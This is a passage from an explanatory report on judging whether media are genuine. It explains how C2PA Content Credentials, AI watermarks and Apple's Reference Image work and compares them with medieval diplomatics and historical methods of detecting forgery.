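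The standard combines two long-established tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs data with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the data and that it hasn't changed since.

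Suppose a press photographer had photographed the damaged Bedworth bridge with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera would first write a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types of assertion and requires two in every record. One describes actions, and here it would record that the camera created the picture. The other contains the picture's hash. The camera can also add the time, the place and its settings.

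The camera then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera stores inside the image file.

Each layer reveals changes to the one below it. If a forger paints a second broken span into the photograph, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger updates the assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if the forger updates the claim, the signature fails. Only someone with the camera's private key could sign the updated claim as that camera.

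The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest sits inside the file and contains the hash. C2PA also lets makers leave out other parts, such as location data that the photographer might want to delete later. In the independent security analysis *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid credential doesn't protect the parts left out.

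Camera clocks can be wrong, so the standard lets the signer ask an outside service for a time stamp, which is a signed statement that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. Without a time stamp, the credential stops being valid when the signing certificate expires, because a checker can't tell whether the camera signed before or after that date. A photographer working offline can add a time stamp later, provided the certificate hasn't expired, but it shows only that the picture existed by then, not when it was taken.

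Next, the picture desk crops and brightens the photograph. The editing software checks the camera's manifest, records the result, and keeps the manifest in the new file as an "ingredient". It then writes and signs its own manifest, which lists the actions it performed and includes a hash of the edited picture. C2PA requires every manifest to record whether the software created new content or opened existing content.

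Readers who receive an edited photograph can confirm that the camera signed a manifest, but they can't compare the camera's hash with the original pixels, because the file no longer contains them. They have to trust the editing software for the link between the two versions. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show small copies of the earlier versions and mark where the edits are, which would let readers judge whether an edit mattered.

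When the newspaper publishes the picture, its system can add a third manifest that records the publication and carries the newspaper's signature. Checking software starts from the newest manifest and works back through the others. C2PA allows gaps in the history, which may occur if somebody edits the picture with software that does not support the standard. A later signer can still vouch for the result, and the reader then relies on that signer.

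Ingredients can also record how someone made a fake. If the person who made the Saltwater Creek picture had used an AI editor that follows the standard, the manifest could have listed the webcam image and the instruction to the AI. But hoaxers can choose tools that leave no record.

### What the checking software finds

A reader can upload the newspaper's picture to Verify, a free public website. The software calculates the picture's hash again and compares it with the recorded one. It does the same for each assertion, then tests the signature with the signer's public key. Next it traces the signer's certificate, in which an issuer confirms who holds the key, back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. It uses the time stamp to check whether the signer signed before the certificate expired.

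docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, which documents a C2PA software library, lists three possible results for a manifest: invalid, valid and trusted. A fourth outcome, and for now the usual one, is that the software finds no manifest.

| Result | What the software found | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | No manifest in the file | Almost nothing, since most genuine pictures have none |
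| Invalid | A damaged manifest, or a hash or signature that doesn't match | Something went wrong after signing, perhaps only a change of size |
| Valid | Everything matches, but the signer may not be on the trust list | The protected parts are unchanged since somebody signed them |
| Trusted | Everything matches, and the trail leads to the trust list | The protected parts are unchanged since a signer with an accepted certificate signed them |

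A file can be "valid" even if the signer's name is false, because anyone can make a certificate with any name on it, and a file signed with that certificate can pass every mathematical test. Only "trusted" means that a recognised issuer has confirmed who the signer is.

### Who gets onto the trust list

Web browsers use lists of accepted certificate issuers to check that a site belongs to the bank whose name it shows. C2PA uses the same kind of certificate but set up its own list, because confirming who may vouch for media is a different job from confirming who runs a website. The list names issuers rather than photographers or newspapers, and any issuer that meets C2PA's published policy can join. C2PA has a separate list for time stamp services.

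Early cameras and programs relied on an interim list of certificates, which C2PA kept while it worked out proper rules. C2PA closed the list to new entries on 1 January 2026, and the certificates on it will expire. A picture signed while one of those certificates was current stays valid under the old rules. C2PA wants checking tools to show which rules apply, so two equally genuine photographs may get different labels because one comes from an older camera.

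C2PA also runs a conformance programme for products that make and check credentials. It began in June 2025 and had approved 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. An approved product's certificate records its security level, so checking software can tell a camera with a well-protected key from a less secure app.

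People disagree about how much approval proves. The guidance calls it an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval rests largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code or how the product functions. If they are right, approval is more like a company's assurance than a test result. They also found faults in how approved software handles certificates.

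### When the record falls off

A picture's hash ties the manifest to one exact version of the file, a link that C2PA calls a hard binding. The link fails when a messaging app makes a smaller copy, even if nobody could see the difference. Screenshots and most uploads to other services discard the manifest altogether.

C2PA therefore allows soft bindings, which help software find the manifest again from the picture. The first type is a watermark, a signal in the pixels that people can't see but software can read. The newspaper's system would hide an identification number in the Bedworth photograph and store a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a reader came across a screenshot, checking software could read the number and fetch the manifest.

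The second type is a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's overall appearance, often from a low-resolution version. Nothing has to be hidden in the picture, and small changes leave the fingerprint the same. But that means the fingerprint might well still match if somebody changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform, as in van Ess's example. C2PA recommends that a person look at any manifest found this way, and Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints only for manual investigations.

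A recovered manifest proves less than one that never left its file. The copy differs from the file the newspaper signed, so its hash won't match. The reader learns that the picture was probably made from a signed one, and must compare the two to see what has changed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a conflict between a watermark and a signed history is also useful, because it gives an investigator a specific reason to look further.

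A skilled person can remove or forge any of these marks, and Young and colleagues expect that well-resourced attackers, such as governments, can defeat all of them.

### Watermarks from the generators

AI companies also watermark what their systems make. Google uses SynthID across its generative AI products, and OpenAI adds it to images made through ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface, according to Gizmodo. Users can also upload a picture to Google's Gemini app to check it for SynthID. Some laws now require marks or checking tools of this kind.

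A watermark shared by several companies is better for viewers than a separate one for each company, because one check covers many generators. But a negative result still means little, since the picture may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, such as an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

Detecting a SynthID watermark doesn't show that a scene is invented either. Apple (2026) said in September that a software update later in the year would add SynthID to most edited images on its devices, depending on the edits. A genuine photograph of the Bedworth bridge could then carry the watermark because someone removed a litter bin from the foreground. This is one reason to prefer a manifest, which can describe the edit.

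### Apple's digital negative

In September 2026, Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The idea comes from film photography, when someone who doubted a print could ask to see the negative.

In the factory, each camera sensor generates a private key that never leaves it, and Apple certifies only the matching public key. The photographer has to switch to Reference mode, which restarts the sensor so that its own software can't change the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data straight after capture, before the phone's operating system receives it. If malicious software on the phone then changed the data, the signature would no longer match. A separate security chip signs details that the sensor doesn't have, such as the zoom.

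Apple also handles time more strictly than C2PA does. According to Apple (2026), the phone collects a signed time stamp about every 15 minutes on average and requests another after it takes the picture. Suppose the phone collects one at 14:00, takes the picture at 14:09 and receives another at 14:10. The signed data include the 14:00 stamp, which didn't exist before then, so the picture can't have been taken earlier. The 14:10 stamp covers the signed data, which shows that the picture already existed by that time. If the phone has no signal until evening, the picture still gets both limits, but they are hours apart.

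Raw sensor data need processing before they look like a photograph. Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, so software has to fill in the others, adjust the tones and compress the result. Most cameras do this before they sign anything. Apple does it on its own servers, and only if the photographer chooses to "develop" the negative. The servers confirm that the signatures are valid and that the sensor and security chip belong to the same phone, then produce a JPEG. Apple has designed these servers so that its staff can't see the pictures, and outside experts can inspect the software.

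Apple then signs the result. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the signature combines an established method, RSA-3072, with ML-DSA-87, a newer one that should withstand quantum computers. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so strangers can't use the signature to tell that two pictures came from the same phone.

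The photographer has an ordinary photograph to edit and a reference version that shows what the sensor recorded. Anyone with both can compare them. If the arrest photograph from Minneapolis had come with a reference version, viewers could have seen that the protester wasn't crying.

Apple expects some fraud to get through, acknowledging that "no security system is perfect" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). Its servers give each picture a confidence score based on whether the data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from a sensor. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that each device checks a picture against a list stored on the device, so nobody learns which picture the device's owner is looking at.

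At launch the feature was unavailable in China, and iPhone 18 Pro users in the European Union could view and develop Reference Images but couldn't take them.

### Apple's case against C2PA

Apple's main complaint is that C2PA systems sign pictures too late. Software processes a picture before the camera adds signed provenance data, so an attacker who controls that software can alter the picture and still get a valid signature. Apple adds that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the record without the viewer being able to tell. It also objects that C2PA can tie a picture to a device or a person, which may endanger photographers in war zones.

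The first complaint is largely right about conventional cameras. Microsoft researchers agree, despite their company's role in C2PA. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results and that devices need secure hardware. The complaint about editing also fits the Bedworth example, where readers had to trust the picture desk's software for the link to the original.

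But these are mostly criticisms of how companies have used C2PA. The standard defines the signed record, leaves product design to makers, and already distinguishes security levels. One reader of Schneier's blog replied that Apple could have done all this within C2PA, which would have let other companies' tools work with it. If every phone maker builds its own system instead, viewers will need software that supports them all. Apple has published tools that let other apps display Reference Images, but so far only for its own operating systems.

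Apple's system proves that a particular sensor captured a particular frame, which is hard to establish about a stranger's photograph, but it doesn't record what a newspaper did with the picture afterwards. C2PA records those later steps, and it also covers video, sound, PDFs and images made by AI. A newsroom could sensibly use a Reference Image for the original photograph and a C2PA manifest for the published version.

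Apple's approach still requires viewers to trust Apple's factory, servers and revocation list. Another reader of the blog observed that Apple now does the vouching instead of the photographer or an institution. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports similar objections from developers, who pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. A frightened photographer may still be better off trusting one large company than using a public certificate.

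### Why this suits pictures better than text

A council can sign a flood warning as a PDF, and software can check it much as it checks a photograph. But if a resident copies a sentence from it into a group chat, the signature isn't copied with the text. Plain text files have nowhere to store the usual manifest, so C2PA lets publishers keep it in a separate file. Young and colleagues say that secure metadata works for text only in formats such as PDFs and Office documents, and they focus on pictures, sound and video.

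Watermarks don't make up for missing provenance data in short texts. Software can watermark a photograph by slightly changing many of its millions of pixels without anyone noticing, but a sentence has perhaps twenty words, and changing one can change the meaning.

Some text watermarks steer the generator's choice of words. Suppose a secret key marks half of the possible words at each point as favoured, and the generator picks a favoured word 60% of the time. Ordinary writing would contain about 50%. A generated 400-word article would contain about 240 favoured words, and fewer than one in 20,000 human articles of that length would reach that number by chance. A generated 20-word message would contain about 12, but so many would also appear by chance in about a quarter of human messages of that length. These numbers are invented, but every method of this kind needs enough words for a pattern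 to show. Watermarks are even harder to detect in factual sentences, because the generator has little choice over a road's name or the time of an accident. Paraphrasing also weakens the pattern.

Young and colleagues note that robust watermarks are also lacking for images in pure black and white, which include many scans of letters and forms.

Text also has no equivalent of the moment when light reaches a camera's sensor. A camera can sign data that came from the scene in front of it, which restores some of the causal link that makes a photograph evidence of that scene. A signature on an application statement, review or personal letter shows that the signer approved the words, but not whether the signer or a chatbot wrote them.

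### What a valid credential proves

Suppose that software marks the newspaper's picture of the Bedworth bridge as "trusted". This means that someone with the newspaper's private key signed the file, and that nobody has since changed the parts that the hash covers. It also shows which claims the newspaper signed, such as a claim that it cropped the picture. The software can prove all of this by calculation except that the key belongs to the newspaper, for which it relies on the certificate issuer.

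In the terms used for other documents, this is strong evidence of integrity and good evidence of the signer's identity. Authenticity still depends on whether the signer told the truth and whether the camera's key was safe. C2PA says that Content Credentials don't indicate whether provenance data are "true". Golaszewski and colleagues warn that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity", a word they use partly to mean accuracy, which no signature establishes either.

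Someone could display a generated picture of a collapsed bridge on a good screen and photograph it. The camera would sign the photograph correctly, because the light did come from in front of the lens. Apple's design has the same limit. Gregory notes that other secure camera apps have long checked for photographs of screens, but that Apple's technical paper doesn't mention whether its fraud checks do. A Reference Image of Klenze's painting of the temple at Agrigento would be an authentic photograph of a painting that shows an impossible view.

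Staged scenes are a similar problem. If Appert had photographed his actors with an iPhone 18 Pro, Apple would have signed the photographs, but not the changes he later made with scissors and paint.

Credentials are more useful against old photographs with new captions, the most common kind of visual misinformation in the fact-checking data. A picture of a bridge that collapsed in 2025 can't have a Reference Image whose earliest possible time is June 2026. But Apple doesn't rely on location, so a picture taken on the same day at another bridge would pass, and the viewer would still have to work out where it was taken.

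How much a credential should change a viewer's mind depends on how common credentials are among genuine and fake pictures. Suppose that 2% of genuine pictures of accidents carry a trusted camera credential, but only one in 10,000 fakes does, because forgers have to photograph a screen or steal a key. A credential then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 200, which takes a viewer from even odds to about 99.5%. A missing credential lowers the chance only from 50% to 49.5%, so Network Rail could have learned almost nothing from the absence of one on the Lancaster picture.

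C2PA's guidance tells readers to be cautious about files with missing credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* fits the present situation better because it treats a manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from a missing one. If 95% of genuine pictures carried credentials and fakes carried none, a missing credential would lower the chance that a picture is genuine from 50% to about 5%. C2PA's advice would then be sound for most pictures, but a passer-by who took a genuine picture with an old phone would find it harder to be believed.

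## How diplomatics judged whether a document was genuine

A medieval judge often had to decide a case based on a letter from a pope or king who was hundreds of miles away or long dead. The person who presented the letter usually stood to gain from it. Diplomatics, the study of how documents are created and passed down, grew out of disputes like these.

Chanceries, the writing offices of popes, kings and bishops, gave their documents features that were hard to imitate. People with reason to doubt a document worked out how to test those features, and later how to judge documents that had lost them.

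In the ancient world, as Duranti explains, a document counted as authentic if a temple, treasury or public office kept it, whatever it looked like. People took advantage of this by depositing forgeries. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian's law code introduced practical rules for recognising them. The rules covered only the outward form of recent documents, so they were no help with a charter (a written grant of rights or property) that was supposedly centuries old.

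### How chanceries built in proof

Many people handled a thirteenth-century papal letter before it could be used. A poem from the 1260s by a Master Heinrich of Würzburg describes one moving quickly through the papal chancery. A clerk writes out the request on the first day, and it reaches the pope on the second. A scribe makes the fair copy on the third, the seal is attached by the fourth, and the traveller can leave Rome on the fifth. Other officials corrected the copy and heard objections from anyone the letter might harm.

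The finished letter carried marks of this process. Its lead seal, the *bulla* that gives papal bulls their name, showed the heads of Saints Peter and Paul. Other features varied with the type of letter, according to the website Medieval Writing. A simple order had its seal hung on hemp and lacked a witness list or elaborate heading, while grander letters had silk. A forger therefore had to know which features belonged together. Anyone who doubted a document could also ask its witnesses. Historians still use witnesses to check a charter's date, since nobody can witness a charter as bishop before becoming one.

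People without a chancery could use a chirograph. A scribe wrote the same agreement twice on one sheet of parchment, put a word such as CHIROGRAPHUM in large letters between the copies, and cut through the word, often in a wavy line. Each party kept one half. If they later disagreed about the terms, they could put the halves together and see whether the letters and edges matched. From 1195 the English royal court added a third copy to agreements over land and kept it. This copy was at the foot of the sheet, and if a party altered one of the others, the change could be checked against the remaining two.

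Chanceries also kept copies. Duranti describes registration as the work of a separate office, which copied the document into a register and gave it a number that then appeared on the document. A register doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever holds the original. In 1102, according to the clergy of York, their dean asked the papal chancellor what Rome had on file about Canterbury's claim to rank above York. The chancellor knew only of the ruling in the register of Gregory the Great, who had died five centuries earlier. Gregory had given precedence to whichever archbishop had been in office longer.

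In 1123, Canterbury's representatives read out nine forged papal privileges at the papal court to support its claim to authority over York. Hugh the Chantor, who wrote for the York side, relates that the Romans asked whether the originals had seals. The Canterbury men conferred and said that the seals had perished or been lost. Some of the Romans laughed, because it seemed odd that lead would perish while parchment survived. They were right to be suspicious, but they missed that the early popes wrote on papyrus, so there should have been no parchment originals.

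### Innocent III's rules for testing a letter

Within months of becoming pope in January 1198, Innocent III caught forgers in Rome with letters in his name and his predecessor's. He ordered bishops to look for more. To help them, he hung one of the false seals beside his own genuine one on the letter that carried the order (Frenz 2019, *Lexikon der Papstdiplomatik*). None of these double-sealed letters has been found.

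A harder case came from Milan that September. A clerk had presented a letter that ordered the cathedral chapter to give him a paid post, and the chapter sent it to the pope to check. Innocent thought the style and handwriting slightly wrong, but the seal was genuine. Then he noticed that the lead was a little swollen at the top. When he pulled the cord on that side, it slid out, and its end showed a cut. Somebody had taken the seal from a genuine letter, warmed the lead, and pushed in a cord to attach the seal to the forged letter.

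Innocent's reply, *Licet ad regimen*, described the forgers' methods, and the version that entered canon law (the law of the Church) lists nine of them. A later commentator reduced the matter to six things for a judge to examine, which the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Forgery, Forger* gives in Latin verse: form, style, thread, parchment, erasures and seal. Together with Innocent's other letters, they make a check that a judge could work through:

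1. Compare the seal with one known to be genuine. Clerks in the thirteenth century counted the dots around the rim, because the number was fixed.
2. Find out whether the seal belongs to this letter. Pull the cord, look for a mend under the fold of the parchment, and feel whether the lead is uneven, which may mean that somebody has reheated it.
3. Look for changes to the text. A forger might scrape out a word or two, wash off everything and start again, or glue a thin new sheet over the old writing.
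4. Read the wording. A pope called a bishop "venerable brother" and nearly everyone else "beloved son", addressed one person in the singular, and gave a monastery's name in Latin.
5. Examine the handwriting and the parchment. These and the wording are the only clues if somebody has slipped a forged letter into a pile waiting for the genuine seal.
6. Ask how the holder got the letter. Only the pope or an authorised official could hand one over.
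7. If doubt remains, ask the office that supposedly issued it.

Pope Innocent III expected people to compare a suspect letter with the genuine ones they already had. In 1200 he scolded an archbishop for acting on a letter that called him "son", when every genuine letter he had received from Rome called him "brother". But Innocent wouldn't condemn a letter over trifles. When one litigant objected that the capital S in *Salutem* ("greetings") had too long a tail, the pope dismissed the complaint as frivolous. He also accepted letters with a few characters scraped away, since scribes corrected their mistakes that way.

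Comparing a document with known examples was only as reliable as the examples the judge had seen. In 1205 the monks of Evesham, who wanted to be free of their bishop's control, produced two privileges in the name of Pope Constantine, dated 709 and 710. Thomas of Marlborough, the monk who argued their case, recalled that Pope Innocent III pulled at the seal and the parchment to see whether they would separate, then passed the documents round the cardinals. Innocent declared that they could not be forgeries, but they were. Like the supposed Canterbury originals, they were on parchment when they should have been on papyrus. Innocent knew the letters of his own time extremely well, but had probably never handled a genuine one from the eighth century.

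### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

Most of Innocent's checks need the original, but the humanists, Renaissance scholars who studied ancient Latin closely, learned to judge a document by its text. Kastenhofer (2015), in *The logic of archival authenticity*, describes how the poet Petrarch did this with two charters in which Caesar and Nero supposedly granted privileges to Austria. Duke Rudolf IV of Austria had ordered the charters in 1358 or 1359, along with five others, to raise his family to the rank of the princes who elected the emperor. The emperor found them odd and consulted Petrarch, who pronounced them forgeries. In 1453 a later emperor from Rudolf's family, Frederick III, confirmed them anyway, and the privileges became law even though everyone could have known they were false.

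In 1440, Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. In the document, the first Christian emperor gives Pope Sylvester authority over Rome and the western half of the empire. Popes used it to support claims to territory in Italy. Kastenhofer dates it to about the middle of the eighth century, some four hundred years after Constantine. Valla worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was at odds with the pope over Naples. This gave Valla a motive for attacking the document, but anyone could check his arguments without trusting him.

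In the Donation, Constantine acts together with his "satraps" as well as the Roman senate. Satraps were provincial governors in Persia, and Valla protested that nobody had ever heard of them in the councils of the Romans. He also objected to the document's chronology. The text is supposed to come from the days just after Constantine's conversion, yet it lists Constantinople among the great bishoprics that must obey Rome. Valla pointed out that the place was still Byzantium then. Constantine had not yet founded his new capital there, and it had no bishop of that rank.

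The reference to Constantinople is stronger evidence of forgery than the word "satraps". A copyist might have substituted that word for an unfamiliar title, but the list of bishoprics is part of the grant itself. Either mistake alone could have an innocent explanation, which is why Valla collected so many.

He also looked outside the text. He argued that if the popes had ruled the West since the fourth century, there should be coins in their names, and nobody had found any. A reader who leaves a website to find out what others know about it does much the same.

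### Papebroch's doubts and Mabillon's answer

Valla had to show only that one text was false, but by the seventeenth century landowners and churches also needed a way to show that old documents were genuine. Gallo (2024), in *Diplomatics: The Science of Reading Medieval Documents*, gives the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as one reason. It settled which territories would be Catholic or Protestant according to the situation 24 years earlier, and people needed documents to prove what that had been. Lawyers and scholars had so many disputes over charters that the disputes became known as the diplomatic wars. In 1672 the German scholar Hermann Conring made the first attempt at general rules for assessing documents.

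Daniel Papebroch, a Jesuit in Antwerp, and his colleagues were trying to separate fact from legend in the lives of the saints, so they had to decide which parchments to believe. In 1675 he published principles for doing this and concluded that many charters of the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks until 751, were false. Duranti considers him wrong about one important example, a charter of King Dagobert I. Papebroch's verdict cast suspicion on all the Merovingian charters, most of which belonged to the Benedictine abbey of Saint-Denis, near Paris.

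Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had lived at Saint-Denis, answered six years later with *De re diplomatica* (1681). He sorted about two hundred documents into broad categories and examined their material, ink, handwriting, language, punctuation, abbreviations, formulas, signatures, seals and office notes. Gallo stresses that Mabillon recognized that chancery practices varied by place and period. A reader who knew only later royal charters, with seals hanging from the bottom, might reject a genuine Merovingian one because its seal sits on the face of the sheet. Mabillon's method was to compare such a charter with others of its own kind.

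According to Kastenhofer, Mabillon accepted that a judgement of authenticity could never be more than an informed opinion. A charter with an impossible feature fails, but one that passes every test might be the work of a very good forger. The Hamburg manuscript scholar Fedeli writes in *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery?* that present-day experts likewise have strong arguments for exposing forgeries and weaker ones for establishing that something is genuine.

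Fedeli's example of a leaf now at Stanford University, once for sale on eBay, shows why it helps to examine many features. A forger wrote it on genuinely old parchment to look like a page of the Qur'an from the first centuries of Islam, so testing only the parchment's age could have made it seem authentic. But the forger didn't know how scribes of that period shaped their letters or split words between lines, and distributed the vowel dots unrealistically.

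The weak point in this method is the choice of comparison documents. Gallo accuses Mabillon's Benedictine successors of circular reasoning, because they drew their rules from charters they already believed were genuine. Suppose a scholar picks ten charters as genuine, finds the same closing formula in all of them, and rejects an eleventh that lacks it. If one monastery forged all ten and the eleventh is genuine, the scholar has accepted the forgeries and rejected the only genuine charter.

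Nineteenth-century editors partly solved this problem by publishing documents from the same chancery that different recipients had kept, so that scholars could compare them. Theodor von Sickel used such comparisons to recognise the scribes and styles of a single office. If the same hand appears in charters kept by two unconnected monasteries, it more likely belonged to a royal clerk than to a forger who worked for both.

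Julius Ficker found that some apparent faults in charters were not signs of forgery. When a charter's date didn't fit the place where the ruler was supposed to have issued it, he realised that the grant and the writing of the charter could have happened at different times. A critic who didn't know this would have rejected genuine documents.

### Duranti's modern account

Luciana Duranti, the archival scholar whose definitions of authenticity and accuracy appeared earlier, adapted these methods for modern records. In a council's letter closing a bridge, for example, the external elements include the paper or file format, the typeface, any stamps or seals, and notes that clerks add later, such as a registration number or the date of receipt. Duranti observes that a person can examine these without reading the document, and that only the original has all of them. A photocopy or screenshot therefore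 gives a checker much less to examine.

Scholars of medieval documents divide the internal elements, or parts of the message, into three. The protocol, or opening, gives the issuer, date, addressee and subject. The text gives the reasons and the decision. The eschatocol, or closing, contains the signatures and says in what capacity people signed. In the council's letter, a wrong job title or a decision without the usual reference to the relevant regulation might raise suspicion.

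Duranti also asks how the document came into being. Someone with the power to make the decision had to make it, and the office had to follow some procedure. A forger might copy the letterhead perfectly, but the council's minutes would contain no decision to close the bridge. Checking such records is often more useful than examining the page, because someone other than the forger holds them.

Custody matters too. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought that if responsible people had held a document continuously, the possibility of forgery was "practically nil". Kastenhofer finds that too optimistic and cites readers who deceived the custodians. In the 1980s and 1990s, the art dealer John Drewe slipped invented sales records into major British art archives to give forged paintings a history. An amateur historian, Thomas Lowry, changed the date on a pardon that Abraham Lincoln signed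 in 1864 to the day of Lincoln's assassination. The document never left the US National Archives, but nobody there noticed the change until 2011.

Duranti separates three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it. It is diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its time and place and has the signature of someone entitled to issue it. It is historically authentic if its contents are true. A document can lack any one of these and still have the other two.

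| Document | Legally authentic | Diplomatically authentic | Historically authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful contract in the proper form, which no official has certified | No | Yes | Yes |
| A truthful papal brief without the usual clause about the pope's ring | Yes | No | Yes |
| An official certificate in the proper form, with false information | Yes | Yes | No |

Duranti uses "genuine" only for a document that is what it purports to be. A perfect imitation of an imperial charter would have every feature that diplomatic authenticity requires but wouldn't be genuine. Duranti's "genuine" is close to what "authentic" means elsewhere in this report. Historical authenticity corresponds to accuracy.

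### Forgers inside the archive

Many forgeries came from the monasteries and cathedrals that kept the archives. Some replaced lost charters. But in England, as Kastenhofer explains, land was often granted orally, so those grants had never had a charter. When a new king threatened to ignore old rights, the clergy, who made up most of the people able to write, forged charters to support them. Some of these charters recorded real grants and others recorded invented ones, and centuries later the two kinds can be nearly impossible to tell apart.

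An abbey's possession of a charter for three hundred years was good evidence that no outsider had altered it, but much weaker evidence of where the charter came from, because the abbey benefited from it.

Insiders could defeat the papal chancery as well. Frenz describes a ring around a scribe called Domenico Gentile, exposed in 1489. The forgers sent an ordinary, cheap letter through every department to collect all the genuine approvals, and made sure that Gentile wrote the final copy. He used an ink without gum, which the ring could wash off, and then wrote a more valuable text in its place. The handwriting was a genuine papal scribe's, so a judge who followed Innocent's check would have found little wrong.

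In the seventeenth century Francesco Mascabruno, an official who handled requests to the pope, forged grants without altering the approved text. He put a harmless summary at the foot of a request that the pope would never have granted. The pope relied on the summary and signed. Mascabruno then cut it off and wrote an accurate one in the remaining margin. He was exposed because people noticed his sudden wealth and the Portuguese ambassador complained to the pope about one of the absurd grants, not through examination of the documents. Mascabruno was beheaded in 1652.

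Frenz doubts that forged papal documents were as common as people often claim, and notes that nobody has studied the question statistically. He also thinks lazy officials helped forgers by applying ingenious controls carelessly.

### Old devices and new ones

A digital signature serves the same purpose as a seal and protects better against some kinds of forgery. The Milan forger could move a seal from one letter to another because the lead had no connection with the words. A digital signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so it fails if somebody attaches it to a different picture. Gentile's washable ink would fail for the same reason. Gregory VII once sent a letter without a seal in case his enemies took the seal and misused it, which they couldn't do with a digital signature.

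A signature doesn't help when someone steals the means of making it. In 1437 thieves stole the seal dies of the Council of Basel, a church assembly. They sawed into the wooden chest from underneath, leaving its four locks intact, and the theft went unnoticed for several days. The equivalent today is a stolen private key, which is why Apple makes its keys inside the camera sensor. A signature also doesn't help when the signer is deceived, as the pope was by Mascabruno's summary. A camera pointed at a screen can sign a misleading image in the same way.

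A chancery's register resembles a public log, a list of records that anyone can inspect and nobody can quietly rewrite. Website certificates are already recorded in such logs. A public log has an advantage over the papal registers because outsiders can hold copies of it, while the registers stayed under the control of the office that issued the letters. But a chancery registered its own letters, whereas anyone could add a fake picture of a bridge to an open log as easily as a real one. The entry would prove only that the picture existed by the date it was logged.

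A manifest, the signed record of a file's history, is meant to do the job of custody. Archivists can say who held a document because they were there, but a manifest has to travel with the file and can become separated from it. Where there is a gap in the history, C2PA lets a later signer vouch for the resulting file, and the papal chancery did this too. In 1213 the monks of Nonantula, in northern Italy, brought Pope Innocent III three tattered papyrus privileges, and his clerks copied them into a new letter under his seal. They wrote the syllables they had guessed in a different script and left larger gaps blank, so that readers could see which words were restorations. A good record of edits to a photograph should likewise show which parts were changed.

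The most important practical lesson of diplomatics is that a genuine document may contain false statements. Chancery clerks knew that people obtained papal letters by lying in their requests, so they added a clause that made the grant conditional on the facts being as stated. The pope vouched for the decision and left the facts to a local judge. Popes themselves also put false statements in genuine letters. Gregory VII's official announcement of his election describes an orderly procedure, but the next letter in his register, to a friend, reveals that it was tumultuous. A credential on a photograph needs a similar limit, because it can show which camera took the picture but can't confirm the caption.

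Diplomatics also teaches that it helps to judge by many features, provided that they are independent. As an invented example, suppose that a genuine charter gets each of five features right 95% of the time and a forger gets each right half the time. If the features are independent, a genuine charter is about 25 times as likely as a forged one to get all five right (0.95⁵ / 0.5⁵). But a forger with a genuine charter to copy may get the wording, layout, handwriting and witnesses right together. If half of forgers have such a model, and only the seal is a separate obstacle, the ratio falls to about 3. Generated pictures raise the same problem. A better generator improves the light, skin and shadows all at once, so a viewer who checks each of them is counting much the same evidence several times.

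The last lesson is to leave a copy with someone who has no stake in the matter, as English landowners did when the court kept the foot of their agreement. A passer-by who photographs a fallen bridge could send the original file to a newspaper or the council straight away. Comparing later versions with that copy could expose alterations and help answer false accusations of tampering, but it wouldn't show that the photograph was genuine when it arrived.

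### Where the comparison fails

A phone photograph has no issuing office, so when it comes from a stranger's account, there is no equivalent to Innocent's last step of asking the office that supposedly wrote the letter. It also has no fixed form, so a passer-by can't frame a bridge incorrectly in the way that a charter's writer could use the wrong greeting. Duranti accepts this limit and warns that studying forms may reveal little about an amateur photograph or a mother's message, because people don't follow strict rules in private.

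The method works much better on pictures that an organisation makes as part of its routine. Delmas (1996), in *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics*, argues that photographs and electronic files can be archival documents like any others, and deserve the same presumption of authenticity if an institution creates and keeps them with the same care. The council's flood webcam at Saltwater Creek is an example. Its view is always the same, so an image that departs from the pattern stands out. Delmas may trust institutions too much, given what Gentile and Mascabruno did inside one, but a stranger's snapshot has no such pattern to compare it with.

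Critics of charters also had an advantage when a forger worked long after a document's supposed date. A monk who forged an eighth-century privilege in a later century had to imitate a world he had never seen, which is how satraps and parchment got into the wrong documents. Viewers lack this advantage with a fake photograph of this morning's bridge collapse, because the faker lives in the same world as they do and the generator was trained on vast numbers of genuine photographs. The closest medieval parallel is a letter forged inside the papal chancery in the pope's own lifetime, which Frenz considers almost impossible to expose.

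Opponents also had strong reasons to examine old documents, as York did with Canterbury's privileges and Alfonso's secretary did with the pope's. Many false pictures, by contrast, reach people who want to believe them, with no opponent there to check them.

Even with these advantages, the critics were slow. Valla's treatise came nearly seven centuries after the Donation. Mabillon was one of the most learned men in France and had the parchments in front of him, but he still took six years to answer Papebroch. Network Rail, by contrast, had to decide what to do about the Carlisle Bridge picture on the night it appeared.

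## How newsrooms, archives and courts vouch for material

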